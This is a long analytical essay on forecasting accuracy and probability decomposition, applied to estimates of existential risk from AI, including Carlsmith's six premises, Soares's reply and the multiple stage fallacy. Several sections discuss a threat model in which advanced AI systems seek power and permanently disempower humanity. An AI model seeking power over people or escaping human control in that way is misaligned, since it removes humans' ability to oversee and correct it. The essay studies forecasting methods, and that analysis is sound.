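Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so their calibration can't be judged. If half of someone's predictions come true, her calibration is excellent if she was 50% confident in them and terrible if she was 90% confident. The forecasts also usually lack a baseline for comparison, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend or a poll of educated people at the time. Without one, a forecaster can build an impressive record by predicting the obvious. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises later checked the forecasts, so the forecasters may have had little reason to try hard.

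Retrospective studies have their own problems. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser finds its model of random guessing unconvincing. He commissioned a follow-up with at least 400 long-range forecasts, which treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The raters marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the raters marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the follow-up, advises against drawing major conclusions from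 it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the review *How feasible is long range forecasting* argued that it makes little sense to ask whether long-range forecasting works in general, because it is trivially possible for some things and trivially impossible for others. It is more useful to ask how quickly accuracy declines on a given kind of question.

The Good Judgment Project provides some evidence on how far the skill carries. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at picking the more likely side. The project's best performers, whom it called "superforecasters", did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. These figures come from an unpublished report whose results Open Philanthropy reproduced. They suggest that the best forecasters lose accuracy slowly in the first year, but nobody can extend the curve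 to 2100 with any confidence.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead that project, had been collecting political forecasts from experts since the 1980s. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Their accuracy did decline, but only slightly. By his measure, experts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% at three to five years or slightly longer.

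Some of Tetlock's questions looked 25 years ahead, so he could not grade them all until 2022. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares specialists and non-specialists with a benchmark that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that actually changed. This benchmark is demanding because no forecaster could have known that share in advance.

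| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: benchmark | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: benchmark | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still did much better than the benchmark. They had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers, and 9% to the rest. Non-specialists had given 52% and 13%. Both groups had small calibration errors, so most of the specialists' advantage came from better resolution. The specialists' forecasts above 50% were false alarms 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Being a specialist made no difference on questions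 about borders.

This is the best evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is thin. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The main statistical comparison uses 126 combinations of country and period, but the same countries recur across three overlapping periods, so these amount to far fewer than 126 independent tests. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The countries they picked also had visible warning signs, such as a weapons programme, whereas people disagree about what the warning signs of an AI catastrophe would be.

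They also found that people adjust too little for time. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 36% chance over ten years and 67% over 25. Forecasters who started at 10% or higher mostly gave lower estimates for longer periods than a constant risk implies. Anyone who collects estimates of AI risk for both this decade and this century should check whether the two are consistent. They need not imply a constant risk, since the risk may change as AI improves, but the forecaster should be able to explain the difference.

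### Catching someone who exaggerates rare events

Extinction is hard to forecast because it is distant and may be improbable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the improbability alone makes it impossible to judge forecasters by their records. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if the first has the better record, this does not make her 1% estimate more credible. She may be slightly better on everyday questions while overestimating rare events ten-thousandfold, and they claim that no scoring rule would adequately penalise her for that.

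Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on a thought experiment in which two forecasters predict events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The exact forecaster always states the true chance. The cautious forecaster does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true chance is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the exact forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better on average under the logarithmic rule, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier rule.

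For the case they describe, these numbers are, if anything, too low. When the true chance p is below 1%, the cautious forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)². Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which the two forecasters agree, the difference is 0.01³/3, or about a third of a millionth of a point. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so detecting this difference takes about two trillion events per forecaster. With the logarithmic score, the average difference is about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025, and the standard deviation is 0.5, so about two billion events are enough.

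However, the calculation assumes that the forecasters predict different events. Almost all of the noise comes from this assumption, because one forecaster may have had luckier questions. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true chance is above 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison.

| Events needed for a 95% chance that the exact forecaster scores better | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
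|---|---|---|
| Different events for each forecaster | 2 trillion | 2 billion |
| The same events for both | 100,000 | 140,000 |
| The same events, all with true chances below 1% | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The 100,000 shared events are enough because about 1,000 of them have true chances below 1%. These chances average half a percent, so about five of the events happen. The cautious forecaster gave each of the thousand a 1% chance, so she expected ten. The other 99,000 events don't affect the comparison, and an organiser who leaves them out needs only about a thousand questions. Five events instead of ten would not conclusively prove exaggeration, since a thousand true 1% chances produce five or fewer events about 7% of the time. But the error is far from "simply empirically undetectable", which is how Narayanan and Kapoor describe it.

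The extreme exaggeration that worries them is even easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chances are one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen, an outcome that would have only a 5% chance if the 1% estimates were right. It is much harder to show that an estimate of one in a million is right, because we would also expect none of the 300 events to happen if each had a chance of one in a thousand.

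A thousand questions is a lot, but feasible. The Good Judgment Project asked up to 150 a year. Finding independent events is harder. Questions about whether each of a thousand banks will fail this year would not be independent, because a financial crisis could bring down dozens of them together. In a year without a crisis, the forecaster who gave the lowest probabilities would look best even if she had badly underestimated the risk of one.

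In Tetlock's data, for example, nuclear specialists in 1997 gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while non-specialists said 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out, the non-specialists would have scored better, with an average logarithmic score of 2.63 against the specialists' 3.21 (lower is better). The absence of a nuclear war doesn't show which group was right, because even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through the 25 years to 2022 without one.

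A proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score, rewards an unsure forecaster for giving the average of her range. If she thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, her best forecast is about 1%. This is ten thousand times the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it correctly combines the two possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates upwards, because a forecaster who says 0% risks an infinite penalty. They think anyone who is unsure will therefore choose the high end of her range, though they acknowledge in a footnote that a proper scoring rule rewards the average.

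A forecaster's record on rare events can show whether she rounds every small chance up to 1%, which would be useful to know about anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%. But a forecaster without that habit could still be badly wrong about AI. She may have learned from past cases how often coups succeed or dams fail, whereas her estimate for AI depends on arguments about systems that nobody has built. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about someone with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Skill often fails to carry over even between subjects that are much more alike. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training did not help with two other probability tasks, and in Tetlock's study specialist knowledge improved forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of borders.

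A record on AI itself would be more relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has correctly predicted when AI would reach various milestones will probably do well on later ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament that also asked about the near future, so researchers can check some of its forecasts within a few years. But a forecaster could predict every AI test score correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the AI systems.

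## Breaking a question into parts

Decomposition replaces an uncertain quantity with several parts from which one can compute it. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, use the example of a new magazine about raising exotic animals to show that people know more about a quantity than they first think. Few people could say how many copies the magazine would sell in a year, but most would put the figure between 1,000 and 100 million. They can do better still by estimating how many people keep exotic animals and what share of them would buy the magazine.

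Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, but people have evidence about parts of the question, such as how quickly AI systems improve and how governments respond to industrial accidents. Whether it helps to estimate the parts separately depends on how large the errors in those estimates are and how they combine.

### Why splitting helps, and when it hurts

The physicist Enrico Fermi was known for reaching rough answers by decomposition, so people call them Fermi estimates. Take a question that Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, put to students: how many pupils dropped out of American high schools in 1969? Someone who has no idea might still reason as follows:

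- The United States had about 200 million people.
- About 30% of them were in some kind of school or university.
- About 25% of those were in high school.
- About 10% of high-school pupils dropped out that year.

Multiplying these gives 1.5 million. The almanac's figure was 2.69 million, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.8.

Splitting the question helps partly because some parts are observable. A census gives the population and school records give the enrolment, so only the last share needs a guess. Errors in different parts can also offset each other, as when someone overestimates the population and underestimates the share in school.

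But errors can also compound. Suppose an estimate is the product of four parts, each typically off by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of 4. (On a logarithmic scale, four independent errors together are typically √4 = 2 times as large as one, and 2² = 4.) If all four errors go the same way, the product is off by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. If a direct guess would have been off by a factor of 10, splitting the question therefore improves the estimate when the errors are independent and worsens it when they all go the same way.

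MacGregor and Armstrong therefore set three conditions. The whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts should not tend to go the same way.

### What the experiments found

Armstrong and his colleagues randomly split classes at the Wharton School, 151 students in all, into halves. One half answered questions directly. The other half estimated parts that the researchers had chosen without knowing the true answers. The table shows the factor by which the median student in each class group missed the truth, where 1 is a perfect answer.

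| Question | True answer | Direct estimates | Estimates from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US families, 1970 | 57 million | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts, 1969 | 2.69 million | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film, 1970 | 51 million | 21, 10, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco grown, 1969 | 1.8 billion | 103, 18, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent in a school contest | 66.5 million | 831, 351 | 148, 185 |

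The students who estimated parts did worse than those who answered directly in only one of the 13 comparisons, and they made fewer huge errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts. The gains were largest on the questions the students knew least about. They varied a lot between groups, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

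The last question was about a contest in which Philadelphia schools sent in handwritten postcards to win a free rock concert. Splitting it reduced the error, but the typical answer was still off by a factor of more than 100. The answer depends on how many postcards a keen teenager will write, and nobody can work that out by splitting the question. Numbers this large also mean little to most people. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that the 1975 article originally gave the total as 66.5 billion postcards, and that nobody questioned the figure when other papers repeated it.

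In 1988, MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran a similar study and also found that decomposition improved accuracy. When MacGregor and Armstrong sorted the study's problems by type, they found that the benefit was uneven. Decomposition cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3 on six problems where the answers were very large and people disagreed widely, such as the amount of petrol Americans used. On five problems with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the number of doctors, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

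They then tested this pattern on 280 new people, again comparing direct estimates with estimates from parts.

| Question | True answer | Direct error | Error from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
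| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition helped on five of the six questions with large answers and hurt on three of the four with small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large ones as about twentyfold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them instead gives a typical gain of about fourfold.

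Decomposition worked badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because the question did not meet the conditions. People were as unsure about each part as about the whole, and their errors in the parts were not independent. The middle half of the direct answers spanned a factor of 10, while the middle half of the answers calculated from parts spanned a factor of nearly 140.

MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as numbers in the millions or in an unfamiliar unit. It also warns that multiplying parts is especially risky when their errors are correlated. In these experiments the researchers usually supplied the parts. *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) found that people can learn to choose their own. It also found that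 a wrong fact in one part can seriously bias the result.

Hubbard, who is more enthusiastic about decomposition, found in his consulting work that splitting a variable into parts often reduced a client's uncertainty before anyone had observed anything new. This is plausible if different employees already knew things that the client had never put together. But a narrower range is an improvement only if the client is still well calibrated.

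All these experiments used facts that someone could look up, and most of the gains came on questions whose answers were very large numbers. The probability of an AI catastrophe can be at most 1. MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to help with very small numbers too, such as one in ten million, because people would tend to guess too high, but they did not test this.

Better evidence that decomposition helps with probabilities comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, in which business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. When the researchers combined the students' conditional probabilities mathematically, the results were more accurate than the students' direct answers, and more consistent when the students retook the questionnaire. One reason was that the combined probabilities were less extreme. However, this experiment also used questions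 with known answers, and multiplying the probabilities in a long chain of steps can push the result towards an extreme.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the best-known decomposition of AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by holding power over people. He fears that such systems would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, and that people would lose control of them.

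He breaks this scenario into six premises, all about the period up to 2070. The probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
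| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives a reason for each figure. For example, he puts the fourth premise as high as 65% because the second and third imply that people are building dangerous systems and are tempted to use them. He doesn't go higher because he expects smaller accidents to come first and make people more cautious. For the fifth premise, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but still far less severe than humanity losing control of the world.

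He stresses that these numbers are unstable. His central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. When he assigns low values to all the premises, or high values to all of them, the result ranges from about 1% to 40%. Simulations that draw a random value for each premise give a somewhat narrower range but miss some of the correlations. He also points out that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it, which may have influenced him.

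He also expects the format to introduce some bias. People may treat the premises as less connected than they are, because it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe if the earlier premises had come true. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every added premise lowers the result.

Finally, the 5% is a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excludes other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as a dictator using an obedient AI system to take over.

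In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%, but his note gives only the new total. Even certainty about the first premise would raise the product only from 5.1% to 7.9%. So faster progress in AI can explain the whole revision only if it also made him more worried about a later premise or about risks the six premises don't cover. Doubling the probability of the fifth premise to 80% would be enough on its own, raising the product to 10.3%.

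### Where two people disagree

Carlsmith published the numbers mainly to make disagreements more productive. A good example is the reply by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares works from a shorter, three-premise version of the argument, which Carlsmith gives in an appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
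|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity, which is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The first premise accounts for a factor of 1.3, the second for 2.7 and the third for nearly 5. So the two disagree mostly about what happens after advanced AI arrives, although people often argue about when it will arrive.

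Much of this depends on whether a smaller disaster would come first and make people act. Soares thinks a useful warning is unlikely, because few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but points to the strong reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation.

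The two totals alone, 5% and 77%, would not have revealed any of this. Decomposition is useful here even if neither total is accurate, because both men should care about evidence on the third premise.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares also objects to the method itself, because he thinks that breaking an event into many necessary steps tends to make it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" as an example. Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, and Trump won it the following year.

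One surprise does not prove that Silver's 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky objects to how Silver reached it. Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his original picture of Trump. In Yudkowsky's view, Silver should have imagined what he would think of Trump after seeing him succeed at every earlier stage.

Suppose a candidate has to get through six stages, and his chance at each is either 10% or 90%. You think the two are equally likely, so your estimate for any single stage is 50%.

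If a separate coin toss decides whether each stage is easy or hard, success at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the next, so the chance of getting through all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

Now suppose all six stages depend on one fact you don't know, such as whether he is a good campaigner. If he is, he has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing all six. If he isn't, he has a 10% chance of passing each stage and a one-in-a-million chance (0.1⁶) of passing all six. If you think the two cases are equally likely, your estimate for any single stage is still 50%, but your estimate for all six is 26.6%, which is 17 times as high as before.

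You can also calculate the 26.6% one stage at a time. Once he has passed the first stage, the odds that he is a good campaigner are 9 to 1, so his chance of passing the second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Each further success makes it more likely that he is a good campaigner, which raises his chance of passing the next stage.

| Stage | Chance, ignoring earlier successes | Product so far | Chance, given earlier successes | Product so far |
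|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 89.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.3% | 89.9% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% | 90.0% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 1.6% | 90.0% | 26.6% |

Multiplying six probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. The probability that several things all happen equals the product of these conditional probabilities, however many stages there are. The same condition applies to stepwise models of AI misuse, because an attacker skilled enough to complete one step is more likely to complete the next.

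People find it hard to write down 90% four times in a row. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with the prediction markets of late March 2016, which gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention if he did. Many people would have called those figures overconfident if they hadn't seen the market price. Calibration training makes people less willing to claim near certainty, which helps with trivia but could make them more likely to set the probability of each stage too low.

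### Does the charge apply to Carlsmith?

Soares argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will reach an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it comes mostly from the multi-step format.

Carlsmith's version with three premises came out at 4.6%, slightly lower than his version with six. If the format had determined the result, the three-premise figure should have been about eight times the six-premise figure. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he was trying to keep the two versions consistent and had become used to thinking in terms of six premises. The effect does appear in Soares's own quick estimates, which multiply to 69% for the six premises and 77% for the three. He takes this as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy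 himself.

In his comments on Soares's reply, Carlsmith says that some arguments do need many things to go right. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply several small probabilities. He thinks the skill lies in choosing the right parts. When a common cause links several premises, a good analyst makes that cause a separate premise. In the campaign example, this means first estimating the chance that the candidate is a good campaigner, then his chance of winning if he is and if he isn't.

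For AI, Carlsmith suggests several possible common causes, including very fast progress and a general inability of governments and companies to deal with the problem. If governments are incompetent, the fourth and fifth premises both become more likely. But he sees no obvious link between how hard it is to make AI systems safe and how soon they arrive.

He also concedes that he may have underestimated one connection. In his comments he says he has been thinking about raising his probability for the fifth premise, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may also be able to take over completely. Soares is asking for this kind of correction, and a higher probability for the fifth premise would raise the total considerably. The fallacy is therefore a good reason to recheck each conditional probability, but it doesn't determine the total, and Soares's 77% depends much more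 on his views about AI than on how he thinks probabilities should be multiplied.

### Counting only the routes to disaster

The opposite error makes an event look too likely. As *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains, an analyst can list many ways for something to happen and slightly overestimate the chance of each. Suppose someone lists ten routes to an AI catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the true chance of each is only 1%, the total is just under 10%.

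Hidden common causes matter here too, but in the other direction, because they lower the total. If all ten routes depend on the same failure, such as nobody noticing that an AI system is dangerous, they may all occur together or not at all. In that extreme case the total is 5%, the same as for a single route, and adding more such routes doesn't raise it.

Someone who lists only routes to disaster can also overlook how many ways there are to avoid one. Soares thinks Carlsmith has made the reverse mistake, by assuming that catastrophe needs many steps and that survival needs only one of them to fail. He shows how different the result looks if survival needs several steps. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for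 these conditions would give a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replies that survival doesn't require all three. People might survive with less time, for example, or with less competent researchers if the technical problem is easy enough. So the 22.5% is a lower bound on survival, as the 5% is on catastrophe. If both numbers were full estimates, they would leave more than 70% for worlds in which humanity neither survives nor suffers a catastrophe, which is absurd. An analyst who breaks down both outcomes can see how much probability she has left out, and has to decide which outcome it belongs to.

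Carlsmith does not think that routes to catastrophe outside his premises make up anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, including them would less than double his original estimate of 5%.

### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

Two years after Carlsmith's report, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a longer chain of steps to reach a much lower probability. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest, they estimated the chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will exist by 2043. They chose ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

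| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots become widely available | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
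| Problems caused by AI do not delay it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Few of these probabilities look extreme on their own, and the lowest is 16%, but their product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know about the multiple stage fallacy and defend their estimate against it, so the question is whether they conditioned each step's probability well enough on the earlier steps.

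A commenter on the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, doubted that the steps were separate. The 60% for algorithms seemed to account for all the ways complicated projects go wrong, and later steps then lowered the total again for similar reasons. If the same difficulty counts against two steps, the product is too low.

Another dispute in the same discussion was about whether AI would speed up its own arrival. A defender of the paper argued that an AI system cannot help build the chips and power plants needed to create it. Only its predecessors can do that, and the defender expected no explosion of productivity in that work. This answers the crudest version of the objection, but it makes the estimate depend on how useful those predecessors turn out to be.

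Events up to October 2026 bear on some steps of a forecast about 2043, though they cannot settle it. Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of its research, and METR tentatively found that AI caused most of the recent acceleration there. Both suggest that the predecessors are already useful for developing software, which is a reason to raise the probabilities of the first two steps. They are much weaker evidence about how fast people can build robots, chip factories and power plants.

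If the first two steps were both certain and nothing else changed, the overall probability would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%. If running costs were also certain to fall far enough, it would be 10.4%. If all five technical steps were certain, it would be 38% rather than 100%, because the five possible derailments would remain.

But raising the estimates for the first steps and leaving all the others alone would be a mistake. If AI systems learn to do most research sooner than expected, investors will probably pay for more chips and power plants, and engineers may find cheaper ways to run the models, so the estimates for those steps should rise too. Faster progress might also lower the estimate for a later step, for example by provoking stricter regulation. The risk of a pandemic may hardly change. Anyone who revises the overall estimate has to work through these links one by one, and two people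 who agree about all the recent evidence could still reach quite different overall estimates.

Even if the 0.4% estimate is correct, an AI catastrophe by 2043 could be more likely than that. The systems that worry Carlsmith only have to outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power. They don't need cheap robots or the ability to replace human workers in nearly every job, so they could arrive before most of the ten steps are complete.

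## Carrying uncertainty through a model

Carlsmith multiplied six single numbers to get 5%, although he was unsure of each one. An analyst can keep that uncertainty in the calculation by giving each input a range and working out how widely the result varies. The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

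### Hubbard's machine lease

Hubbard's example in *How to Measure Anything* is a factory that can lease a new machine for $400,000 a year but cannot cancel early. The factory's estimators give 90% intervals for four quantities.

| Quantity | 90% interval | Midpoint | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance savings per unit | $10 to $20 | $15 | $3.04 |
| Labour savings per unit | −$2 to $8 | $3 | $3.04 |
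| Raw material savings per unit | $3 to $9 | $6 | $1.82 |
| Units made per year | 15,000 to 35,000 | 25,000 | 6,079 |

The yearly savings are the sum of the first three quantities, multiplied by the fourth. The midpoints give $24 × 25,000, or $600,000, so the lease looks safe.

To run the simulation, the analyst also has to choose a shape for each range. Hubbard uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, for all four. The middle 90% of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing the width of each interval by 3.29 gives the standard deviation. The savings still average $600,000, but in about 14% of the simulated years they fall short of $400,000 and the factory loses money, and in about 4% it loses more than $100,000.

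The midpoints alone aren't enough to calculate these percentages, and adding a best and a worst case doesn't help much. The savings are $165,000 if all four quantities are at the bottom of their ranges and $1,295,000 if all are at the top, but these two figures don't show how likely a loss is.

The 14% figure depends on the four quantities varying independently. If the three kinds of savings per unit always rose and fell together, the factory would miss its break-even point about 22% of the time, even with every range in the table unchanged.

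### An empty galaxy

In 1950, Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each should have produced many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this is puzzling only because people multiply single-number estimates and ignore how uncertain those estimates are.

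They illustrate this with an invented case. The chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we replace each factor with its average, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer draws the nine factors at random, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations because a few runs produce hundreds or thousands, but in the median run we would expect only about nine.

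The real calculation uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors. These include the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets where life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Sandberg and colleagues simulated the equation in two ways, first by drawing each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates, and then by using their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is.

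| | Published estimates | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of civilisations | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

The second simulation gives an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, yet it also makes it more likely than not that we are alone. This result depends heavily on the judgement that nobody knows even roughly how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues gave that rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They point out that their result describes our state of knowledge and is not a new measurement.

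In this model, the absence of aliens is only weak evidence for the worrying conclusion some people draw from it, that civilisations tend to destroy themselves. This is because new evidence mostly changes the estimates that were most uncertain to begin with. Depending on the observations included, the median estimate for how often life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median estimate for how long a civilisation lasts fell by a factor of about two at most.

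### Distributions on Carlsmith's premises

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied the first of these methods to AI. Bates asked 42 people from the AI risk community about a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. The modified premises assume that someone invents advanced AI, and they exclude disasters that people cause on purpose.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
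| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

A program then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarizes the results by averaging the logarithms of their odds and converting back to a probability. This average, the geometric mean of the odds, is 1.6%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

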